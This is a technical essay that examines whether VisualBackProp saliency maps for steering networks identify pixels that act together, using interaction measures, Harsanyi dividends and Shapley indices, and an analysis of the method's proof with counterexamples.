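# Do saliency maps identify groups of pixels that act together? The claim and how to test it

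## The claim that a map shows pixels working together

A saliency map is an array with one number for each pixel of an image, and that number is meant to show how much the pixel matters to a neural network's output. Engineers usually lay the map over the image as a colour, strongest where the numbers are highest, and check whether the network responds to sensible parts of the scene. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name and made the unusual claim that its maps find sets of pixels that contribute to the output together, and not just individual pixels. Each number in the map still belongs to one pixel, so a bright patch can look like a unit without showing that its pixels act together. Testing the claim therefore requires a careful definition of what it means and of which experiments could support it.

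### Images, networks and maps

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (a colour image has three). Bojarski and colleagues trained one of their networks on greyscale road images of 640 by 135 pixels, so each image was 86,400 numbers. The network computed one number from these, the angle of the steering wheel.

The steering network did this with ten convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers of 1,024, 512 and 1 units. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, 3 by 3 in this network, across its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under the grid at each position. The results for one grid, laid out by position, form a feature map. The first layer produced 32 feature maps, and the last convolutional layer produced 128, with only 17 values each. Each layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each weighted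 sum, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative result with zero. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum over all the values of the layer before, wherever in the image they came from.

Many methods can produce a saliency map from such a network. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorts most of them into two families. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. Occlusion-based methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. VisualBackProp multiplies together the averaged feature maps that the network has already computed, working back from the deepest convolutional layer to the image, so it fits neither family. All of these methods produce one value per pixel.

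Testing a map usually involves removing pixels, which means replacing their values with a chosen reference value, called the baseline. The baseline can be black, a blur, an average, or a filling that another program generates. Molnar warns that this choice has a big effect on the explanation. For example, filling a painted lane line with the grey of the surrounding asphalt makes the line disappear, but filling it with black leaves a black stripe on the road, and the network may respond to that stripe too.

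Someone must also choose a threshold before a map picks out a set of pixels, and the highlighted set is then every pixel whose saliency exceeds that threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the set might be one lane line, and at 0.3 it might be both lines and the bumper of a parked car. VisualBackProp rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so the brightest pixel scores 1 even if it has little influence on the steering.

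A saliency map should be faithful, meaning that the pixels it scores highly are the ones that change the network's output. You can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. Molnar ran three methods on a photograph of a dog behind a book, which a network had classified as a greyhound with a probability of 35 percent. Two of the maps highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, and the third highlighted only the book. The network may have responded to the book, so the third map could be faithful even though it looks absurd, and there is no ground truth to check it against.

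### Where the claim comes from

Bojarski and colleagues, who worked at NVIDIA, New York University and Google, needed a debugging tool for networks they were training to steer a car directly from camera images, without hand-written rules about lanes. Such a network outputs only a steering angle, which doesn't show whether it was responding to the lane markings or to a shadow. An engineer wants to know this while the car is moving, so the method had to take less computation than the network's own pass over the image. Their method, VisualBackProp, took 2.0 milliseconds per map on average on a GeForce GTX 970M graphics card, compared with 24.6 milliseconds for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the network's output and works back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a share.

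The maps looked useful. As training went on, the bright areas settled on the lane markings. Lines running across the road stayed dark, as they should, since drivers don't steer by them. In some images the network seemed to depend on other cars instead of the markings, and on one sharp turn the map was poor and the steering error was more than 20 degrees. Bojarski and colleagues judged all of this by eye, and they noted that the performance of visualization methods is hard to measure and that no standard measure existed.

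They offered theory as well as pictures. As far as they knew, earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees, and theirs had some. The abstract states that they "theoretically confirm" that the method finds "sets of input pixels, rather than individual pixels", whose members "collaboratively contribute" to the network's prediction. The theoretical part partly explains "collaboratively". They argue that a pixel can have a large gradient but contribute little, whereas their measure takes into account the "collaborative properties" of neurons. By this they mean a neuron's ability to take a substantial part in the inputs of later neurons that themselves have a high impact on the final feature maps. This describes how one pixel's value travels through the network, and whether it also describes a set of pixels depends on the theorem.

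Two details in the same paper make the claim look less secure than the abstract suggests. Bojarski and colleagues describe LRP as a method that shows the contribution of single pixels, but they report that its maps are very similar to those from VisualBackProp. If so, a viewer could not see collaboration in the maps, and the claim has to depend on the mathematics. In their conclusion, they mention only the regions of the image with the highest influence on the output, and not collaboration between pixels.

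### Three things the claim could mean

In the weakest version of the claim, the *region reading*, the highlighted pixels as a whole strongly influence the output. Suppose a network scores how wintry a photograph looks only by counting white pixels, each of which adds 0.001 to the score. For a photograph of a ski slope, a map highlights the 600 pixels of snow. Covering them all with grey lowers the score by 0.6, so the region reading is true, even though each pixel adds its 0.001 regardless of what the others look like.

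The *interaction reading* says that pixels in the highlighted set influence the output through one another and not only each by itself. Here the everyday case is a bicycle, and a network that gives a high score only when it finds two wheels. What the front wheel is worth now depends on whether the back wheel is in the picture. Dependence can also take the form of substitution. In one pair of consecutive road images from the VisualBackProp paper the left lane marking disappears in the second frame, and the bright area moves to the marking on the right. If the network can steer by either line, then losing one line matters little while the other is visible and a great deal once it is gone. (Two frames from a moving car don't prove that this is what happened. The rest of the scene changed too, and the steering error went from -2.65 degrees to 3.21.)

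Readers can easily slip from the region reading into this one without noticing. Another of Molnar's photographs shows a bowl of ramen, which the network classified as a soup bowl with a probability of 50 percent. One map highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Molnar suggests that the network may have relied on the combination of eggs and chopsticks or, as another map might suggest, on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. He rightly concludes that we do not know. The map has one number for the egg pixels and another for the chopstick pixels, and the idea that they act in combination is the viewer's inference.

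The strongest reading, the *grouping reading*, is that the map shows which pixels belong together. A network might detect people by finding two eyes and a mouth in the right arrangement. Given a photo of two friends, its map would highlight four eyes and two mouths. For the grouping reading to hold, the map would also have to show which two eyes go with which mouth. A human viewer can match them instantly, but does so from experience with faces and could do it just as well without the map.

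Each reading needs its own evidence. To test the region reading, it is enough to remove the whole highlighted set and compare the drop in the output with the drop from removing the same number of pixels elsewhere. This experiment cannot test the interaction reading, because the output could drop by 0.6 whether 600 pixels each added a little or all of them depended on one another. Telling these cases apart requires removing parts of the set separately as well as together. The grouping reading further requires finding which parts depend on which, then showing that the map itself separates them.

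So evidence for one reading does not establish the next. The snow-counting network satisfies the region reading but completely fails the interaction reading. The pixels in the snapshot do interact, but that alone is no reason to think the map has grouped them by face. Interacting pixels may also have little influence, since two pixels can depend on each other completely and still barely change the output.

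Bojarski and colleagues assert the region reading in their conclusion. In the abstract, they assert at least the interaction reading by using the word "collaboratively" and drawing a contrast with individual pixels. The phrase about identifying sets suggests the grouping reading but doesn't require it. Some of the wording in their follow-up paper also suggests grouping. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, and calls the highlighted parts of the image "salient objects", including lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars and a half-hidden construction vehicle. An object is a group of pixels that belong together. But the paper defines salient objects simply as the most salient sections of the image, and its test concerns regions, since it shifts those sections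 and records the steering angle.

The difference matters in practice to an engineer. If the region reading holds, she knows the car steers by the lane markings. But to predict how it will steer where one of the two lines has worn away, she also needs to know how each line's effect on the steering depends on the other line.

### Who has used the maps since

Researchers who train compact networks to drive or fly have used VisualBackProp for almost a decade. They take its maps to show regions, and none of the accounts of the maps cited here mentions groups. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, cite the method in their work on a lane-keeping controller of 19 neurons. Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, used it on networks that fly a drone towards a red cube. They treated a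 bright patch on the cube as a sign that a network had learned the true cause of the right flight path, which is a bold inference but still one drawn from a region. In February 2026, Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, applied the method to lane keeping with liquid networks, whose internal time constants change with the input. They introduce the maps as showing which pixels have the most impact and then discuss them as regions: the road, the horizon, the roadside. They also added noise to the camera images and measured how far the maps changed, which tests stability but not whether pixels act together. Other users need even less from the method. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second model that learns from the maps to predict steering errors, and *A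 Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists VisualBackProp as a computationally efficient heuristic for finding influential input pixels.

*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which used VisualBackProp, describes the map as a region of interest that contributes significantly to the output. It then questions even that claim, because VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, which makes it difficult to say the region truly contributes. This objection is serious because the 2016 steering network has three fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the steering angle, and their weights can make a strongly active feature affect the angle a lot or not at all.

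## Define joint contribution before testing for it

All three readings of the claim concern what happens to the output when some pixels are missing. Let $N$ be the set of all pixels in the image and $S$ any subset of it. Then $v(S)$ is the network's output when the pixels in $S$ keep their values and every other pixel takes its baseline value. The output on the original image is $v(N)$, and the output when every pixel takes its baseline value is $v(\varnothing)$. The same definitions apply if the units are image patches or words in a sentence.

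The single effect of pixel $i$ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus i)$, where $N\setminus i$ means every pixel except $i$. The joint effect of two pixels is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$. If the pixels act separately, their single effects add up to their joint effect. Any gap is the interaction of the two pixels at the full image:

$$I(i,j)=\text{single effect of } i+\text{single effect of } j-\text{joint effect of }\{i,j\}$$

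$$I(i,j)=v(N)-v(N\setminus i)-v(N\setminus j)+v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$$

A network with three pixels is small enough to work out by hand:

$$f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3$$

Suppose all three pixels have the value 1 and the baseline is 0. Because of the ReLU, pixels 1 and 2 contribute 2 together and nothing separately, while pixel 3 contributes 1 regardless of the others. The output is 3. Removing either pixel 1 or pixel 2 lowers the output to 1, so each has a single effect of 2. The single effect of pixel 3 is 1. The single effects of pixels 1 and 2 add up to 4, but removing both pixels lowers the output by only 2, because removing either one already eliminates the pair's whole contribution. The interaction is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

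Every method that covers one pixel at a time double-counts interactions between pixels. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that such a method credits the whole interaction to each pixel involved.

Suppose $r=\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, with both pixels at 1 and the baseline at 0. One bright pixel is enough to give the full output of 1. Removing either pixel alone changes nothing, so both single effects are 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The two lane lines could be such a case, and an engineer who covered one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

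A positive interaction means that the pixels have their full effect only together, and a negative one means that they can replace each other. Either would support the claim that the saliency map identifies pixels that act together.

### Effects that belong to a whole set

The pair formula doesn't cover effects that need three or more pixels. For those, the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from game theory, measures what a set of players earns together and no smaller group among them earns:

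$$w(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of pixels in $S$, and the sum runs over every subset $T$ of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself. The formula gives $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$ for one pixel and $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$ for two. The alternating signs subtract what the smaller subsets contribute, leaving only the effect of the complete set.

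In the network $f$, pixels 1 and 2 give an output of 2 when both are present and 0 when only one is, so their dividend $w(\{1,2\})$ is 2. Pixel 3 has a dividend of 1. All the other dividends are 0. For example, the dividend of the three pixels together is 3 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 0. The dividends for $r$ are 1 for each pixel and −1 for the pair.

The dividends of all the parts of $S$ always add up to $v(S)$, with nothing left out and nothing counted twice. This identity holds for any list of values $v(S)$, even random ones, so it can't be evidence about how a network works. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, prove it for every possible way of masking an input, but they go too far in taking it as a guarantee that the dividends faithfully explain the network. Another property is more useful for testing the claim. If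 a pixel always adds the same amount to the output, whichever other pixels are present, then every larger set that contains it has a dividend of zero. Pixel 3 in $f$ is such a pixel. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists this property among the dividend's axioms.

Calculating every dividend for $n$ pixels requires a masked image for each of their $2^n$ subsets. Twelve patches require 4,096 masked images, and the full calculation is impossible for the 86,400 pixels of a VisualBackProp road image. Anyone calculating dividends for a real image therefore has to use a few large patches or a selection of sets.

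The dividend of a pair can differ from its interaction at the full image. Deng and colleagues imagine a network that scores how much a scene looks like a study as $3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. With all three objects present, the score is 5. Removing the desk, the lamp or both lowers the score by 2, so the interaction of desk and lamp at the full image is 2. Yet their dividend is 0, because without the book they add nothing. The dividend of 2 belongs to the set of all three objects. In general, the interaction of two pixels at the full image is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain both. Here, the interaction shows that the desk and the lamp depend on each other in this picture, and the dividends show that they do so only when the book is present.

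### Sets that suffice and sets that the network needs

People often say that pixels "work together" when they mean that the network needs all of them to reach its answer, which is a different property from interaction. This property is defined relative to a threshold for the output. A set of pixels is sufficient if the output stays at or above the threshold when every other pixel is removed, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A set is necessary if removing it from the full image takes the output below the threshold, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is necessary.

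For the plain sum $x_1+x_2$, with both pixels at 1, a baseline of 0 and a level of 2, the only sufficient set is {1,2} and each pixel is necessary. But the interaction is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For $r$ with a level of 1, the pixels do interact, yet the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2}, and the only necessary set is {1,2}. So the size of a minimal sufficient set is no evidence of whether its pixels interact, either with each other or with pixels outside the set. Sufficiency also depends on the level. Lowering the level for the plain sum from 2 to 1 makes pixel 1 sufficient by itself, even though the network is unchanged.

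*SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives each set two scores instead of using the level. The sufficiency score is the output when only the set remains, divided by the output on the full image. The necessity score is the drop in output when the set is removed, divided by the same full-image output. In $f$, pixel 1 scores 0 for sufficiency and 2/3 for necessity. In $r$, it scores 1 for sufficiency and 0 for necessity, and in the plain sum it scores 1/2 on both.

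If the baseline image gives an output of zero and the network only adds up its pixels, the two scores are equal for every set. A gap between them is therefore a sign that the set interacts with the rest of the image. On a photograph of a gull, Xuan and colleagues found that the head was sufficient and the bottom wing necessary. A plain sum over regions would have ranked the head and wing the same way on both scores. The scores can't detect interaction inside the set, though. In $f$, the set {1,2} scores 2/3 on both, even though its two pixels depend on each other completely.

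### What to do with effects of three or more pixels

Even twelve patches have 4,083 sets of two or more, which is too many dividends to read. Researchers therefore often compute scores only for single pixels and pairs, and must then choose how to assign the effects of larger sets to those scores. Three well-known indices do this in different ways, but all build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides each dividend equally among the members of its set.

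The formulas below give the score of a pair $\{i,j\}$. Each sum runs over every set $T$ that contains both pixels, and $t$ is the number of pixels in $T$. For the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, the user must choose the maximum size of the sets that get a score, which here is two.

$$\text{Shapley interaction index:}\quad \sum_{T}\frac{w(T)}{t-1}$$

$$\text{Shapley-Taylor index:}\quad \sum_{T}\frac{2\,w(T)}{t(t-1)}$$

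$$\text{Faith-Shap:}\quad \sum_{T}\frac{6\,w(T)}{t(t+1)}$$

When $T$ is the pair itself, $t = 2$ and every formula assigns the pair its full dividend. The formulas differ only in how much of each larger set's dividend they assign to the pair.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens developed in game theory, averages a pair's interaction over every possible selection of other pixels. Its scores need not add up to the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) requires that they do, and gives each single pixel exactly its own dividend. It divides an effect of $t$ pixels equally among the $t(t-1)/2$ pairs they form. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses regression to choose scores for single pixels and pairs whose sums come as close as possible to $v(S)$ over all sets $S$, with an exact match for the full image and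 the baseline image. The best fit usually assigns part of a large effect to single pixels, often with the opposite sign.

Applied to the study example, the rules give these scores:

| Measure | Book | Desk, lamp (each) | Each of the three pairs | All three objects | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3⅔ | ⅔ | 1 | 2 | 10 |
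| Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | 3 | 0 | ⅔ | no score | 5 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 2⅔ | −⅓ | 1 | no score | 5 |

A reader who saw only the pair scores would think that the desk and the lamp interact on their own. Only the dividends show that the interaction involves all three objects.

The indices can disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues describe eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction. In the full team, the interaction of any two people is −0.1. Faith-Shap gives each pair a similar value, −0.091, while the Shapley interaction index gives 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1, because a person working alone produces nothing and so scores 0, which leaves the team's whole output of 5.5 to be divided among the 55 pairs. The dividend of a pair is even further from −0.1,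 at +1.9, because it compares two people working without the rest of the team with one person working alone.

Dhamdhere and colleagues give their own counterexample, a network that outputs 1 when at least half of its features are present. With three features, it outputs 1 when any two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero, which they consider a flaw because the network depends on combinations of features. The score is zero because it averages two opposite interactions. When the third feature is absent, both features in the pair must be present for the network to output 1, and their interaction is +1. When the third feature is present, either one is enough, and their interaction is −1. Faith-Shap's formula also gives every pair a score of zero.

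The best pair of measures for judging a saliency map is I(i,j) at the full image and the dividends. The claim is about a particular image, and I(i,j) is computed from images close to it, while the dividends show how many pixels an effect needs. However, dividends of small sets come from images that are almost entirely baseline, and a network may respond to those in ways that have little to do with the photograph. An index that averages over many contexts can give a pair a score near zero even if the two pixels interact.

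### The baseline can create or hide an interaction

Every quantity so far depends on $v(S)$, which depends on the baseline. In $f$, pixels 1 and 2 have an interaction of 2 when the baseline is 0. With a baseline of 0.5, a mid-grey, removing pixel 1 leaves $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5+1-1)+1=2$, so pixel 1 has a single effect of 1, as does pixel 2. Removing both leaves 1, so the joint effect is 2 and the interaction is 0, although the network and the image are the same. A baseline of 0.25 gives an interaction of 1.

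Changing the baseline can also change the sign of the interaction. Suppose a network multiplies two pixels, one bright (0.8) and one dark (0.2). With a black baseline of 0, their interaction is 0.16. With a grey baseline of 0.5, it is 0.16 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.25 = −0.09. The sign reverses because going from grey to the real image makes one pixel brighter and the other darker.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that some baselines are wrong because they don't really remove the pixel. Their example is the function $w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ at $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$, where $w$ is a constant. With baselines of 2 and 3, the function has a single dividend, $w$, for the pair. With a baseline of 1 for both, it has four: $2w$ for the empty set, $-4w$ and $-3w$ for the single variables, and $6w$ for the pair. They prefer the baseline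 that gives the simplest account. They scored several baselines by how much of the original effects remained after masking and how much new effect appeared, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, black scored 1.17, blur 0.42 and the average value 0.30. On small colour photographs the order was reversed, with black scoring 0.66, blur 0.73 and the average 0.80.

No simple baseline was best on both kinds of image. The paper's learned baseline had the lowest scores, 0.22 and 0.12, but its purpose is to keep such effects few. If an engineer wants to know how much the pixels interact, making interactions small isn't a fair reason to pick a baseline.

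Filling the gap with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. If a program predicts the missing pixels from the ones that remain, a pixel that the network doesn't use can still affect the output by changing the prediction. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the Shapley-Taylor index can then give a nonzero score to a feature that the function doesn't use. Suppose that the output is simply the value of pixel 1, that pixel 2 always has the same value as pixel 1 in the training images, and that both are 1 here. If one pixel is missing, the program restores it exactly from the other. If both are missing, it fills in the average, say 0.5. Removing either pixel alone therefore has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 0.5, so the interaction is −0.5 even though the network doesn't use pixel 2.

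The choice of output matters for a similar reason. Ren, Li and colleagues measure a classifier by its log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and two pixels each add 2, so that both together add 4. The pixels don't interact on that scale, but the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either pixel and to 0.98 with both, which makes the interaction about −0.28. Reports of an interaction should therefore name the baseline and the output. A sign that stays the same under several baselines is much better evidence than a sign found under one.

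### What each reading requires

The effect of a set, which is what the region reading is about, can even have the opposite sign to the set's interaction. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example of "bad" and "awful" in a film review. Together the words make the predicted sentiment more negative, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive.

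When a highlighted set has more than two patches, subtracting the joint effect from the sum of the single effects can miss interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel. In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\min(x_3+x_4,1)$, with all pixels at 1 and a baseline of 0, the single effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the joint effect is 2. The difference is zero even though $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$ and $x_3$ interacts with $x_4$. Testing the interaction reading therefore requires measurements on smaller parts of the set. In the table, $H$ is the highlighted set.

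| Reading | What to measure | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Region reading | The joint effect of the highlighted set, $v(N)-v(N\setminus H)$, and the joint effects of other sets of the same size | Removing $H$ changes the output no more than removing the other sets |
| Interaction reading | $I(i,j)$ for pairs of patches in $H$, and the dividends $w(T)$ of sets $T$ of two or more patches in $H$ | All of these are close to zero under several baselines |
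| Grouping reading | The dividends $w(T)$ in $H$, compared with groups that a rule fixed in advance reads off the map | Dividends are as large for sets that cross the map's groups as for sets within one group |

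## What the VisualBackProp proof establishes

Bojarski and colleagues support their claim about sets with two definitions, three lemmas, a theorem and a remark. These give an exact formula for the number that VisualBackProp assigns to each pixel, but they don't give a value for any set of pixels, so they contain neither the interaction $I(i,j)$ nor a substitute for it. VisualBackProp's formula also differs from the one that Bojarski and colleagues define as a pixel's contribution, and they did not prove that the two produce similar maps.

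### How VisualBackProp computes a map

VisualBackProp reuses the activations (the values after ReLU) that the network has already computed for the image. It has five steps:

1. Average the feature maps of each convolutional layer, position by position, which leaves one averaged map per layer.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the deepest convolutional layer to the size of the layer below it.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map of that lower layer.
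4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, down to the input image, whose pixel values are the last factor.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

The enlargement in step 2 is a deconvolution, which copies each value to all the positions its kernel (the small grid of weights) covered and adds the copies where they overlap. According to *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018), the deconvolution has the same kernel size and stride (the number of positions the kernel moves at each step) as the original layer, but all its weights are 1 and its biases are 0. The network's learned weights therefore affect the map only through the activations they produced.

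VisualBackProp is based on the idea that deeper feature maps contain less irrelevant information but have lower resolution, so it multiplies them by shallower maps to restore the detail. A shadow on the road may strongly activate the first few layers, but if the deepest layer is inactive over that part of the image, the product there is zero and the saliency map doesn't highlight the shadow.

### Contribution as a flow through the network

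Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's contribution by treating the network's computation as a flow through a graph. Each pixel's value flows along its connections to the next layer, and each connection multiplies the flow by its weight. Each neuron sums its inputs, the bias and ReLU remove part of the sum, and the rest flows onward.

Lemma 1 is the statement that this flow reproduces the network's activations. Its proof also includes a count of the connections. If a layer has $f$ feature maps and kernels of $m$ by $r$, each pixel or neuron below it, except those at the border, feeds $m\cdot r\cdot f$ neurons. In the steering network, each pixel away from the border feeds 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 neurons in the first layer.

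Definition 1 covers networks without biases. It sets the contribution of pixel $i$ to

$$\phi(i)=x_i\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}w_e$$

Here $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $w_e$ is the weight of connection $e$. The sum runs over every path $P$ from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. Each path passes through one neuron in each layer, so a pixel has many paths. A score of this form, called a path sum, multiplies the weights along each path, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the pixel's value.

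Biases complicate this because a neuron with a bias passes on more or less than it receives. Definition 2 therefore replaces the network with one that has no biases but the same activations on the given image. Lemma 2 gives the correction factor for each weight. If a neuron receives a total of $z$, subtracts $b$ and outputs $a=z-b$, each input gets credit for the fraction $a/z$ of what it sent. For example, if two inputs send 3 and 1 and the neuron subtracts 1, it outputs 3, and the inputs get credit for 2.25 and 0.75.

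Lemma 2 as printed does not match Lemma 3, but its proof in the supplement does, because it gives $a/z$, which equals $a/(a+b)$ for any active neuron. This is the only common factor that makes the credits add up to the neuron's output, so the mismatch does not affect the rest of the theory.

Lemma 3 puts the corrected weights into Definition 1:

$$\phi(i)=x_i\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}w_e\,\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}$$

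The activation $a_e$ and the bias $b_e$ belong to the neuron at the far end of connection $e$. The neuron subtracts $b_e$, so a layer with a bias of −1 in the usual notation has $b_e=1$. This formula is the reference measure, which VisualBackProp would have to approximate for the theory to support its maps.

### The reference measure is a form of relevance propagation

The reference measure gives one number per pixel, and its rule for sharing credit is older than VisualBackProp. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show "the contributions of single pixels" to a prediction. If an input contributes $x_iw_i$ to a neuron's total input $z$, LRP's basic rule gives that input the fraction $x_iw_i/z$ of the neuron's relevance, which is the share of the output credited to that neuron.

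This rule can start at the last convolutional layer, with each neuron's relevance set to its activation $a$. In a one-layer network, pixel $i$ then gets $x_iw_i\,a/z$ from each neuron it feeds. Because $z=a+b$, this is the term in Lemma 3. Each further layer adds another factor of the same form. The reference measure is therefore basic LRP applied to the convolutional part of the network.

It also has LRP's conservation property. The shares an active neuron distributes to its inputs add up to its activation, since $\sum_i x_iw_i\,a/z=a$. Applying this layer by layer shows that all the pixel scores add up to the total activation of the last convolutional layer.

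This total, which covers the whole image, is the closest the theory comes to a value for a set of pixels. The scores in a smaller set need not add up to the pixels' joint effect. Suppose three pixels, each with the value 1, feed a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. The output is 1 and each pixel scores ⅓, so pixels 1 and 2 have a combined score of ⅔. But removing both lowers the output by 1, as does removing either one alone.

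Bach and colleagues also give a version of the rule with the bias in the denominator. Each input to an active ReLU neuron then gets a share $x_iw_i/a$ of the neuron's relevance, and the shares no longer sum to 1 because the bias absorbs or adds relevance. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that for ReLU networks this version is the same as multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same result for linear layers and recommends the gradient form because it avoids dividing by numbers that may be close to zero.

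The two versions are closely related. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes LRP as the chain rule for gradients, except that the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input replaces its slope. The factor $a/(a+b)$ in Lemma 3 is such a ratio if the bias counts as part of the nonlinearity.

This undermines the contrast that Bojarski and colleagues draw with gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, their reference measure is the pixel's value times the gradient of the last convolutional layer's total activation. Multiplying by the pixel's value answers their objection that a pixel can have a large gradient but contribute little, at least for dark pixels. The result still measures single pixels rather than sets of pixels.

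The reference measure isn't a reliable standard for single pixels either. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.9x_2+0.9)$ and both pixels are 1. The output is 1, but the weighted inputs add up to 0.1, so the factor $a/z$ is 10 and the pixels score 10 and −9. Removing pixel 1 lowers the output by 1, and removing pixel 2 raises it by 0.9. The scores therefore have the right signs but are ten times too large. Bach and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own version and propose adding a small constant to the denominator.

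### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 gives the formula for what VisualBackProp itself computes before the final rescaling:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(i)=c\;x_i\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every pixel, so the rescaling removes it. The remaining expression is a path sum, like the reference measure, but the factor for each connection is just the activation $a_e$, without the weight or the bias.

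A small example shows why the proof works. Two layers have two feature maps each, and the kernels cover a single position. At one position, the lower maps have the values 3 and 1, and the upper maps have 4 and 2. VisualBackProp multiplies the averages, 2 and 3, and gets 6. Four paths pass through this position, one for each pairing of a lower map with an upper map, and the products of the values along them are 12, 6, 4 and 2. These sum to 24, four times 6, so $c$ is ¼. Larger kernels only add more paths, which the deconvolution sums in the same way.

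The theorem is correct, but the small case shows that the formula leaves out the weights between maps. VisualBackProp counts all four pairings equally, even if the weight between two of the maps is zero and nothing flows from one to the other.

Multiplying each connection's factor in VisualBackProp's formula by $w_e/(a_e+b_e)$ gives the reference measure. Bojarski and colleagues don't prove any limit on how much this changes the scores. They write only that the reference measure "might" be a near-monotonic function of what VisualBackProp computes, meaning that the two would rank pixels in almost the same order, and a footnote leaves the relation to later work. This fairly describes what they had shown and is much more cautious than the abstract.

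### Two networks that get the same map

The two measures can differ even on a one-dimensional image of three pixels with the values (1, 1, 0). Networks A and B each have one convolutional layer with one feature map, a kernel of size 2 and a stride of 1. The kernel covers pixels 1 and 2 at its first position, and pixels 2 and 3 at its second.

Network A has the kernel (1, 1) and a bias of −1. At the first position it computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and at the second 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so its activations are (1, 0). Network B has the kernel (0, 1) and no bias, so it copies the right-hand pixel at each position. Its activations are also (1, 0).

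VisualBackProp uses only the activations, the kernel size and the image, all of which are the same for both networks. The deconvolution copies the activation of 1 to pixels 1 and 2, and multiplying by the pixel values gives (1, 1, 0) for both networks.

The reference measure gives the networks different scores. In network A, the first neuron receives 2 and outputs 1, so the measure credits pixels 1 and 2 with half of their contributions, and the scores are (½, ½, 0). In network B, pixel 1 has a weight of zero and pixel 2 supplies the whole activation, so the scores are (0, 1, 0). VisualBackProp thus gives its highest score to a pixel that has no influence on network B.

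With the total activation as the output and a baseline of 0, the two networks compare as follows:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Reference measure | (½, ½, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| LRP with the bias in the denominator | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Single effects | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Interaction of pixels 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is relevant to the claim about collaboration. In network A, pixels 1 and 2 affect the output only together. In network B they don't interact, because the output is the sum of pixels 2 and 3. The map is the same for both networks, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the two bright pixels act together.

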